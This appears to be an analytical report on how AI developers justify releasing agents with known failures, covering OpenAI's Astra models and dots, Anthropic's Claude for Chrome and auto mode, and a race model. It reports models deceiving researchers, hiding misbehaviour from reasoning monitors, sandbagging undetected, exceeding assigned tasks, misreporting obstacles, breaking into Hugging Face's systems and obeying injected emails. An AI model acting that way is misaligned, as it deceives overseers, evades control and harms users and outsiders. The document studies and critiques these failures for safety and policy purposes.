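Besides the monitor on Astra's reasoning and actions, the announcement described systems to detect misuse and training for Astra to refuse harmful requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the models' cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI didn't state what refusal rate it required, so the figures show an improvement but not whether Astra met a fixed standard.

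OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, starting with a limited set of organizations, and planned to extend access to all paying customers within days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A staged release this quick gives staff a chance to catch obvious faults but little time to learn about rare ones. OpenAI restricted access to the strongest cyber abilities for longer.

Besides Astra's tendency to leave incriminating information out of its reasoning, OpenAI disclosed that its monitors failed to notice when the model deliberately underperformed in a test, as the company had told it to. A model that hides an ability may be released with weaker safeguards than it needs. OpenAI had already put Astra in its highest cyber category, so hidden cyber skill couldn't have lowered that rating. The finding casts more doubt on tests of the model's other abilities and its willingness to obey.

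OpenAI's tests and its monitor both rely on Astra's reasoning to reveal misbehaviour, so two parts of OpenAI's safety argument share an assumption. If the model's reasoning leaves out signs of misbehaviour, both may miss it unless it shows in the model's actions.

Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, criticized the release, warning that a model so aware of being tested might be behaving well to pass. OpenAI responded to similar doubts in part by changing the system card. On 9 September, six days after the release, it added that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Customers who had relied on the zeros in the first version had to return to the card to learn this.

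### Refusing GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which drew on The Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, however, the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behaviour. Persistence can contribute to both success and unauthorized behaviour. An agent that tries a fifth approach after four failures will finish more long tasks, but it will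 also find more ways around a refusal.

Jain's "bar" sounds like an absolute threshold, but a no-regression rule would also have blocked the model, because it had done worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying in scope and reporting its actions. OpenAI could instead have released it with stricter monitoring or narrower permissions, but those protections work less well for a model that misreports what it has done, since users rely on its reports to decide what to check.

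The refusal is evidence that OpenAI's alignment tests can stop a commercially valuable product, though it applied to only one model in the generation. On 26 October, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra. The tests of Terra also covered whether the model obeyed warnings and avoided deception.

### Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the main findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra:

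- It performed similarly on most alignment tests, particularly those that measure agents' work.
- It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.
- It resisted some attempts to get around its restrictions less well, so OpenAI adjusted the point at which it refuses high-risk requests.
- It showed more signs of recognizing tests.
- It was better at evading the monitor of its reasoning in some tests.

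A strict no-regression rule would have stopped this release. An agent that leaves out obstacles might say it has updated the customer database without mentioning that it couldn't open 40 records. GPT-6.1 Astra had also fallen short on accurate reporting. It may have been much worse at this than GPT-6.2, or its problems with scope may have been the deciding factor. Without comparable failure rates for both models, outsiders can't tell how much inaccurate reporting OpenAI will accept.

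Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve and the challenges get harder. The point about misleading tests is strong, because if GPT-6.2 Astra recognizes tests more often, the same score is weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers. But the model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's private tests in December, which is some evidence against this argument.

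An outside test can also change a product before its release. SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI models, received access on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening when its outer layer of filters was switched off. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. The updated model refused every request in the same test, again with the filters off.

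Versions with all the safeguards intended for customers had refused these requests throughout. If the rule were only that risk must be acceptable after safeguards, OpenAI could have changed nothing. The repair added a second barrier in case the filters failed, so testing each layer separately was worthwhile. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release, which would have left little time to fix any serious new problem without a delay.

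### A bar that the developer sets and judges

Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra but didn't want to rely on the company's word alone. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices shouldn't depend only on a voluntary process and called for independent oversight. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may leave its cause in place. To show that it had fixed the problem, OpenAI would need evidence from tests it had not used during the repair.

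Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield argued that governments should set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing GPT-6.1 Astra to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is a good argument for a minimum standard, but no carmaker can promise that brakes will never fail, so regulators and manufacturers still have to decide how rare a failure must be. Baronchelli also noted that the information released by then didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

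A developer has good reasons to help set the standard for release, since its staff know the model best and have more time and data for testing than outsiders. But they also work for the company that loses money when a launch is delayed. Even honest staff may interpret an ambiguous result generously when the alternative is to miss a release date.

If developers published test results for the models they rejected, outsiders could better judge what standard a model must meet for release. Suppose OpenAI reported that, on the same test, a version it rejected took an unauthorized action in 6% of runs and one it released did so in 3%. Its limit for that test would probably lie between the two, and it would need to explain a later release at 7%. Publishing the limit before testing would be even better. Either way, an independent tester would need to check the figures.

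### Earlier gates and stricter requirements

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release, the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when customers get access. OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

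A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that OpenAI trains the models without an internet connection, and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It also says that when someone orders a research process to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

An agent that acts every five seconds could take only seven more actions during a 35-second shutdown, but the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. If staff need half an hour to decide whether an alert is real, a faster shutdown saves little time. The automatic stop is more useful against a repeat of the Hugging Face incident because it doesn't require a person's decision, but it works only if the monitor detects the connection.

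These gates come well before the decision to release a finished product to customers. Before a company's own staff can use a model, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough to read their code and run commands on their systems. A model could pass the gate for internal use and never be released.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

Axios reported on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and some had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

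If a company restricts a model to its staff, far fewer people can misuse it or suffer from its mistakes, and criminals can't sign up for an account. The company can monitor every session, limit the model to a few tasks and withdraw it within minutes. It can also gather evidence from people who know how to recognize a failure and are paid to report it.

A developer's staff may give a model access to more sensitive systems than any customer would, including the company's source code, its security controls and the software that trains the next model. An agent that hides a fault in a safety test could affect every later release. OpenAI's framework therefore requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability.

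Internal use also provides less evidence about an agent's reliability. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks will appear about every ten days if staff give the agent 100,000 tasks a day, but about once a day if customers give it a million. Most of the internal tasks may involve programming, so staff could use the agent for months and learn little about how it handles refunds. Outsiders would learn even less, because a company that never releases a model has less reason to publish a system card or invite independent testers.

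OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic's point, since it harmed an outside company while the agents were still being tested.

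## Reasons developers give for releasing agents with known failures

OpenAI released Operator knowing that it failed to ask for confirmation in 8% of the cases where it should have. It also released GPT-6 Astra knowing that it still made unauthorized transactions in workplace tests. Developers give several reasons for such releases, besides the argument that a rival will release a similar agent anyway. Two products are useful for judging those reasons: Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's Claude operate a customer's web browser, and dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents.

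### Real use reveals failures that tests miss

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude for Chrome to 1,000 subscribers as a pilot, although its own testers could still hijack the agent. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes a malicious email that told the reader to delete messages for security reasons. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. New safeguards stopped that attack and reduced the success rate of attacks across 123 test cases from 23.6% to 11.2%.

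Anthropic's main reason for going ahead with the release was that "Internal testing can't replicate the full complexity of how people browse". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* similarly argues that assessing systems both before and after release helps the company better understand hazards in real settings. Developers call this approach iterative deployment.

Experience at Anthropic and OpenAI supports the argument. Users noticed that Claude Code had become forgetful before Anthropic could reproduce the problem, and OpenAI found failures in a long-running model only after staff had started using it. Nobody can write a test for every website a customer might visit, so a developer that waited until it had found every failure by testing would never release an agent.

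But a pilot finds some failures more easily than others. If an agent often clicks the wrong button, 1,000 people will soon notice. They will learn much less about attacks, because criminals have little reason to write malicious web pages for a tool that almost nobody uses. So a pilot without attacks is weak evidence about what will happen when millions of people have the agent. Users also miss some failures, such as when the agent forwards an invoice to a stranger.

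Anthropic's announcements don't include the number of attacks the pilot's users encountered, so outsiders can't tell how much the company learned from the pilot. To make its case, a developer would need to count the tasks and failures in a pilot, give people a way to report problems, and publish what its tests had missed. The users, who volunteered, bear some of the harm from failures. So do the people who wrote to them, who never agreed to take part even though the agent can read their messages.

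### How Claude for Chrome spread

Anthropic widened access quickly and published several attack success rates along the way.

| Date | Who could use it | Published success rate of attacks, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to Max, a premium plan | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% |
| December 2025 | All paid plans | No new figure |
| July 2026 | All paid plans | Under 0.08% |
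| August 2026 | All paid plans, as a finished product | 0% to 0.3%, depending on the model |

The November figure is for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the four models Anthropic tested that month. The July figure is for Claude Opus 4.8 and comes from Anthropic's safety guide for users. Anthropic changed its tests as well as its models and safeguards, so the table doesn't show a steady fall in risk.

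Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* shows how much the measured success rate of attacks depends on the test. Attacks on newer models had a 0% success rate on the original test, so Anthropic replaced it with a harder one that used attacks from professional testers. On the new test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 16.7% of the time, even with the best safeguards available in November 2025. That is about 12 times the 1.4% Anthropic had published when it opened the product to all Max subscribers, though Anthropic also changed its grading and some settings, which may explain part of the gap.

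The safeguards also looked much weaker on the new test. In November they had cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, but against the stronger attacks they cut it only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Customers who used the browser agent that winter were probably much more exposed to skilled attackers than the published rate indicated.

Agents have improved since then. On the harder test, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without extra safeguards. None succeeded once Anthropic added its newer safeguards, which include a separate model, called a classifier, that checks each action before it runs. The 0.3% figure is for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic confirmed by hand that all the successful attacks on it were in low-severity scenarios.

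At the start of the pilot, Anthropic said that it wanted to get the rates "much closer to zero" before making the product more widely available, but it didn't name a target. In November it opened the product to all Max subscribers while warning that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk", and 24 days later it extended access to every paid plan. The pilot would have been easier to judge if Anthropic had publicly committed to a condition for expanding it, such as fewer than 1% of attacks succeeding on a fresh set written by outside professionals. If the 2026 test is a fair guide, Opus 4.5 would not have met that condition.

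### The new version is safer than the old one

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "our most aligned model" at launch and compared it with the models customers were already using. On computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra caused a misaligned outcome in 2.4% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5%. With Auto-review, a second model that can block risky actions, the rates were 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol.

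As with the shop's refund agent, delaying the release does harm if customers keep using the old version. On tasks as hard as these, every 1,000 runs with Sol instead of Astra would produce about 25 more misaligned outcomes, even with Auto-review on.

The total harm also depends on how much people use the agent. OpenAI told customers they could delegate tasks to Astra "with greater confidence", so many will presumably give it more work. If the failure rate falls from 4.3% to 1.8% but customers assign four times as many tasks, the number of failures rises by about two-thirds. Some of the extra failures will affect people other than the customer, such as recipients of messages the agent should not have sent.

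The comparison is also less useful for a new kind of product. Dots use the same model as Codex, but they take on continuing responsibilities and look for work without being asked. OpenAI ran Astra in both harnesses on an especially difficult selection of its workplace tests and found similar rates of severe misalignment, with a rate of 0.84% for dots. This is good evidence that the new harness didn't make the model much worse at those tasks. But the test doesn't compare a dot with the user's own judgement, which is what the dot replaces for someone who used to read their own email and book their own flights.

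A developer that relies on this reason should compare the complete products on the same realistic tasks and publish the measures that got worse along with those that improved. It also needs a rollback rule that states in advance how many severe failures in the first 100,000 tasks would lead it to restore the old version. The rule works only if the developer detects failures quickly.

### Users approve important actions

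Developers often say that an agent must get permission before it does anything important. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) reports that US subscribers can approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can set their own rules and that a separate check runs before a dot acts.

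When an agent has to ask for approval, the decision stays with the person whose money is at stake and who knows what they wanted. Geoffrey Fowler would probably have refused a request to spend $31.43 on eggs. But approval protects users only if they read the requests, and the best figures on whether they do come from programming agents.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users would also approve most requests, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous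 commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline engineers call approval fatigue.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real customers may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting an automatic alternative. But a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off, which suggests that many customers don't want to check each command. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can do almost anything on a computer.

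These findings cast doubt on OpenAI's estimate that confirmations cut Operator's risk from mistakes by about 90%. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, so a 90% reduction requires users to reject about 98% of the mistakes they are shown. If they rejected only 13.6%, as the testers did, confirmations would cut the risk by about 13%. The reduction for shopping is probably between these two estimates, because a wrong price is easier to spot than a dangerous line of code.

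People review an agent's requests better when the requests are worth their attention. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. A developer can therefore protect users more by asking for approval less often, at points where the user can see what is about to happen and what the consequences will be.

Anthropic has moved further from human approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews risky actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, compared with about 14% for the testers. Adding human approval to the classifier would have helped very little, because testers stopped six of the 116 commands that it missed.

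The classifier did worse in an earlier test on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of invented cases of overeager behaviour, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security.

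Automatic approval has since become the default in Claude for Chrome too, although users can switch it off. In 2025 Anthropic described permissions, including requests for confirmation, as the first line of defence against prompt injection. Stronger evidence supports the newer argument that a classifier checks actions better than a tired user does. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

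A developer that keeps relying on users to approve an agent's actions should test in its own product whether they refuse bad requests, by showing consenting customers harmless imitations and publishing how many they refuse. Otherwise, asking for approval mainly shifts blame to the user, because someone who clicks "yes" for the sixtieth time in an afternoon appears to have agreed. If the agent then sends a spreadsheet of salaries to the wrong person, this also harms the employees listed in it, who were never asked for approval.

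### Access is limited, or the product is a preview

A small release limits how many people an agent can harm and lets the developer choose users who understand the risk. For Claude for Chrome, Anthropic looked for trusted testers whose computer setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and it blocked the agent from financial websites.

These limits often don't last long. The dates for auto mode come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) and its later announcement.

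| Product | First release | Wider release | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | 1,000 Max subscribers, August 2025 | All paid plans, 18 December 2025 | Less than four months |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Team plan, 24 March 2026 | All Claude Code users, 10 July 2026 | Three and a half months |
| Dots | Pro subscribers, 29 September 2026 | Plus subscribers worldwide, 2 December 2026 | Two months |

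Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans five weeks after its wider release. A feature can therefore go from an opt-in experiment to an opt-out default in less than five months.

When dots launched, people with personal accounts needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, to use them. When Ortiz (2026) asked about this limit in *Dots opens up*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI tested dots with selected Plus subscribers in November, then opened them to all Plus subscribers, which it said more efficient models had made possible. Neither the computing power dots need nor the efficiency of the models is evidence of how often dots make mistakes.

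A high price is also a poor way to select cautious users. People who pay $100 a month for an assistant may have more valuable accounts to connect to it than the average customer.

OpenAI gave dots new abilities as it widened access. Dots can now sign in to websites using a password manager, and OpenAI plans to give them their own email addresses. Evidence from the first two months may therefore be of little help in judging the new uses. Dots are also becoming the default on Enterprise accounts (from 13 January, according to Ortiz), so some employees may get one because their employer didn't turn it off.

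A preview can justify releasing an agent with known failures only if the developer says what would end the preview. Suppose a company previews an email agent with 5,000 customers who each give it 20 tasks a day. The company could promise to widen access only after 300,000 tasks without a confirmed leak of private data, and to suspend the agent if it finds one. Without a leak, the preview would take three days. By the rule of three, it would show a leak rate below 1 in 100,000 for similar tasks, provided that the tasks were independent and the company detected every leak. The company would restart the count whenever it gave the agent a new permission, such as access to passwords. People who write to these customers would still bear some of the risk, but there would be fewer of them than in a full release, and the company would have a clear reason to stop.

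### What OpenAI tested before releasing dots

OpenAI launched dots the day after it confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The dots appendix in the GPT-6 Astra system card covers several risks of agents that keep working and look for tasks on their own, with strong evidence for some risks and limited evidence for others.

In each of the 100 runs of the largest test, OpenAI sent a dot 500 simulated emails, including 166 that another AI model had written to make the dot disclose private information, forward mail or redirect payments. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In a second test, the attacking model revised its emails in response to the dot's behaviour, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

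If the 16,600 attacks were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 1 in 5,500. But they all came from the same attacking model, and emails in the same run shared an inbox and a dot. Applied to the 100 runs instead, the rule gives a much weaker limit, with an attack succeeding in fewer than 3% of such inboxes.

Human testers impersonated coworkers, shopping sites and other agents, and found weaknesses that these results don't reveal. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy in response to their early findings, and the changes worked in the scenarios it retested. OpenAI still released dots with "known vulnerabilities". It considered the release appropriate because the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, were often hard to reproduce, and required either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several apps.

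An attack's difficulty is reasonable to consider, since an attack that takes an expert a week threatens fewer people than one anybody can copy from a website. But attackers can share or automate a technique once someone has found it. Users who want an assistant that handles everything may also commonly give it very permissive instructions. OpenAI could support its argument by publishing how many real users give such instructions and how many of the known vulnerabilities it has fixed since launch.

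The most worrying result came when OpenAI gave dots a series of ordinary, related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without the user saying so. Graders flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of samples with seven tasks and 19.7% of samples with twelve. They found no severe violations, and letting the model reason more improved the result for the longer series.

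If the risk had been the same in every task, the rate for twelve tasks would have been about 14%. The higher figure suggests that a dot may become more likely to overstep as its history grows, but chance could explain some of the difference, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of samples. At three tasks a day, a dot would reach twelve tasks in four days and 100 in about five weeks. The results don't show what happens after 100 tasks.

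OpenAI also tested what dots do when circumstances change mid-task. They behaved correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which someone explicitly changed their permissions. Seventeen successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%. If a business wants to revoke a dot's access, it is therefore safer to do so in the account settings than to rely on the dot to obey a message.

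Monitoring after release can also miss problems. OpenAI's system ranks the problems it detects and alerts the security team to the most serious ones. In tests of deliberate evasion, the model sometimes avoided the alert, about as often as Astra did without the longer working time. OpenAI judged that the safeguards together were sufficient for release, and said it would keep testing and fixing dots while customers used them.

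### The benefits outweigh the errors, and people err too

Altman presented dots as "an AI helper that always has your back", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The benefits OpenAI describes are mostly modest, such as catching an increase in an internet bill or watching for a suitable apartment, but they could add up across millions of people. Someone who struggles with paperwork may gain much more than a few minutes of saved time. If a developer considers only an agent's errors, it overlooks the benefits customers miss while they wait for the release.

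Anthropic reports that users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Those customers chose auto mode, so they may already have differed from the others, and more changes don't always mean better software. A fair test would assign teams to auto mode at random and measure the faults in their code as well as how much they produced.

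The comparison with human error is better supported, because the classifier beat the testers on the same dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment, since users chose their own mode and may have done different kinds of work in each.

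The argument that people err too can also set too low a standard. Anthropic compared auto mode with an average user who clicks through the requests. It acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. A hospital or bank that already requires two people to check important changes should compare an agent with that procedure.

Agents can also make larger mistakes than most people could in the same time. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 computing units at once and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. The classifier blocked the commands. A person might stop the wrong process, but would be less likely to stop 2,000 before noticing.

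Even when an agent does more good than harm overall, the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. Suppose an agent saves an accountant $5 worth of time on each of 1,000 tasks, but on one of them it sends a client's tax records to a stranger. The accountant gains $5,000, while the client gains little or nothing and may spend months dealing with identity theft. To justify the release by its benefits, the developer or the accountant would have to count the client's full loss and arrange to compensate the client.

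### The developer discloses the risk and the user accepts it

Developers who disclose risks respect the customer's right to take a risk that someone else would refuse, and they let outsiders challenge their reasoning. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its Claude for Chrome announcement and the accompanying support article to the security risks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised to "be clear about what remains uncertain", and the appendix on dots does report several unflattering results.

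A warning is useful only if the customer can act on it. Anthropic advised the pilot's users to start with websites they trusted and to keep the agent away from financial, legal and medical sites, which is easy advice to follow. OpenAI's acknowledgement of known vulnerabilities in dots is harder to use, because it appears near the end of a long technical document and doesn't describe the flaws in enough detail for a customer to avoid them. OpenAI has a good reason to be vague, since a precise description would help attackers, but customers can't knowingly accept a risk that is kept partly secret from them.

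The terms of service largely determine how much of the financial loss falls on a customer who accepts the risk. Under the terms that applied to US consumers in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their services without a guarantee and capped their liability. The cap was the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months for OpenAI, or the previous six months for Anthropic. If an agent sent $5,000 to a fraudster, a customer who had paid $20 a month for a year and had a valid claim could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, unless the law overrode the limit.

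These terms weaken the argument from acceptance. A developer that is confident in its agent could promise to refund unauthorized purchases up to a stated amount, much as card companies do for fraud. That promise would give the developer a financial reason to measure and reduce such failures. Customers would also learn more about the agent's reliability from it than from a general warning that the agent can make mistakes.

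People outside the contract haven't agreed to accept an agent's failures. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A job applicant hasn't agreed to the risk that a recruiter's dot will include their medical history in the wrong email. The applicant may have no account with OpenAI and may not know that an agent sent the message, so a feedback button inside ChatGPT doesn't help them. A developer could identify its agents in the messages they send, include an address where anyone can report a problem, and count those reports when it decides whether to withdraw the product.

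## How competition affects release timing

Developers also argue that holding an agent back achieves little if a rival releases a similar one anyway. Competition makes waiting more expensive, because customers may buy from a rival instead. How much this affects the release date depends on what else the developer could lose.

### A simple timing model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose each week of further work reduces an agent's failure rate, *p*, by a proportion *a*, and each week of waiting costs the developer *L* in lost business. After release, customers give the agent *N* tasks. Each failure does harm worth *h*, and the developer bears a share *s* of that harm through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers.

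Another week of work lowers the failure rate by about a × p, which saves the developer s × h × N × a × p. The developer gains by waiting as long as this saving is larger than L, so it releases the agent when p falls to L/(s × h × N × a).

Suppose N is 10 million, h is $50, s is 0.1, a is 0.1 and L is $100,000. The developer then releases the agent at a failure rate of 2%. At that point, another week of work would prevent about 20,000 failures and $1 million of harm, but the developer would save only $100,000, which is what the week would cost. The other $900,000 of benefit would go to people who have no say in the decision.

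| Assumptions | Failure rate at release | Weeks of work, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2% | 16 |
| Lost business doubles to $200,000 a week | 4% | 9 |
| Developer bears half the harm | 0.4% | 32 |
| Developer bears all the harm | 0.2% | 39 |
| Failure rate falls twice as fast | 1% | 12 |

If a rival's launch doubles the cost of waiting, the developer releases its own agent seven weeks earlier, with twice the failure rate. But competition can also raise s, because customers who can easily switch will leave over failures that they would have tolerated from a monopoly. If L and s both double, the release date doesn't change. The effect of competition on the release date therefore depends largely on whether customers notice failures and can tell which company's agent has fewer.

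In practice, a developer rarely knows p and usually fixes the easy faults first, so the value of a shrinks over time. In the model, a developer whose progress slows to 5% a week releases at 4%, because further work helps so little.

### A race between several teams

In the timing model L is a fixed number, but in practice it depends on rivals, who are making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of contest, specifically a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, in which finishing first matters enormously.

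Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (full). Its score is its ability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its level of precautions and otherwise ends in disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

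The researchers then looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They first assumed that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth e times the level of precautions, because that level is also the probability that the project avoids disaster. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when precautions equal μ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

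The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ set to 2, which means ability can matter up to twice as much as precautions.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
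| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity between teams raises the danger, and having more teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know each other's abilities. When every team knows all the abilities, the leader's level of precautions equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to full precautions, so a leader with a rival just behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. However, extra teams reduce the risk if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then gamble on low precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

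These assumptions fit today's agents poorly. Several companies sell agents at once, the second to launch can still win most of the customers, and a failure usually harms some users without ending the competition. The model also doesn't include customers who might refuse a careless team's product. Its percentages therefore can't be used to estimate the risk of a real launch. But the same reasoning can still lead a company to drop precautions that it would prefer everyone, including itself, to keep.

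### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests (summarized in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). According to the story, which relied on eight people familiar with the matter, staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, and the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI had previously allowed months (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*).

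Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats more of what the newspaper's sources said. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, and they found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Someone who was testing o3, which OpenAI released a few days after the story appeared, explained the hurry by saying "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". This is direct testimony about motive, though from an unnamed person who may not have helped set the date.

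OpenAI replied that it had shortened some of its tests by automating them, and that it had tested its models and reduced their catastrophic risks. Its Preparedness Framework, updated the same month, mentions a "faster cadence of model deployment" and calls for automated tests that can keep up. The framework attributes the faster cadence to advances in reasoning, which can give a model new abilities with less training, and doesn't mention rivals as a cause.

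A short test period does not prove that a product is worse. In the timing model, a developer that doubles the speed at which it reduces failures releases four weeks earlier and with half the failure rate. But automation speeds up some kinds of testing much more than others. A developer can run 100,000 prepared tasks overnight, but the people who found GPT-4's dangerous abilities in the third month were looking for things that nobody had yet written a test for.

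Anthropic has also found that speed and thoroughness conflict. In 2024, it lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because the shorter interval had forced teams to focus on frequent testing at the expense of more comprehensive testing and better methods. Anthropic (2026) also reported that the results of an extensive laboratory trial of biological risks it supported remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

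### Launches brought forward

A company's own statement is the clearest evidence that a rival changed its release dates. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". His statement establishes the cause, but not which products OpenAI moved, by how many days, or whether anyone skipped a test.

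Competition's role is more disputed in the December 2025 release of GPT-5.2. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model later that month but moved the date up under pressure from Google, whose Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that an internal "code red" had brought in more resources and helped with the release, but was not the reason the model came out that week. Both accounts could be partly true, since extra resources can help a company finish a model early even if it doesn't choose the date to match a rival's.

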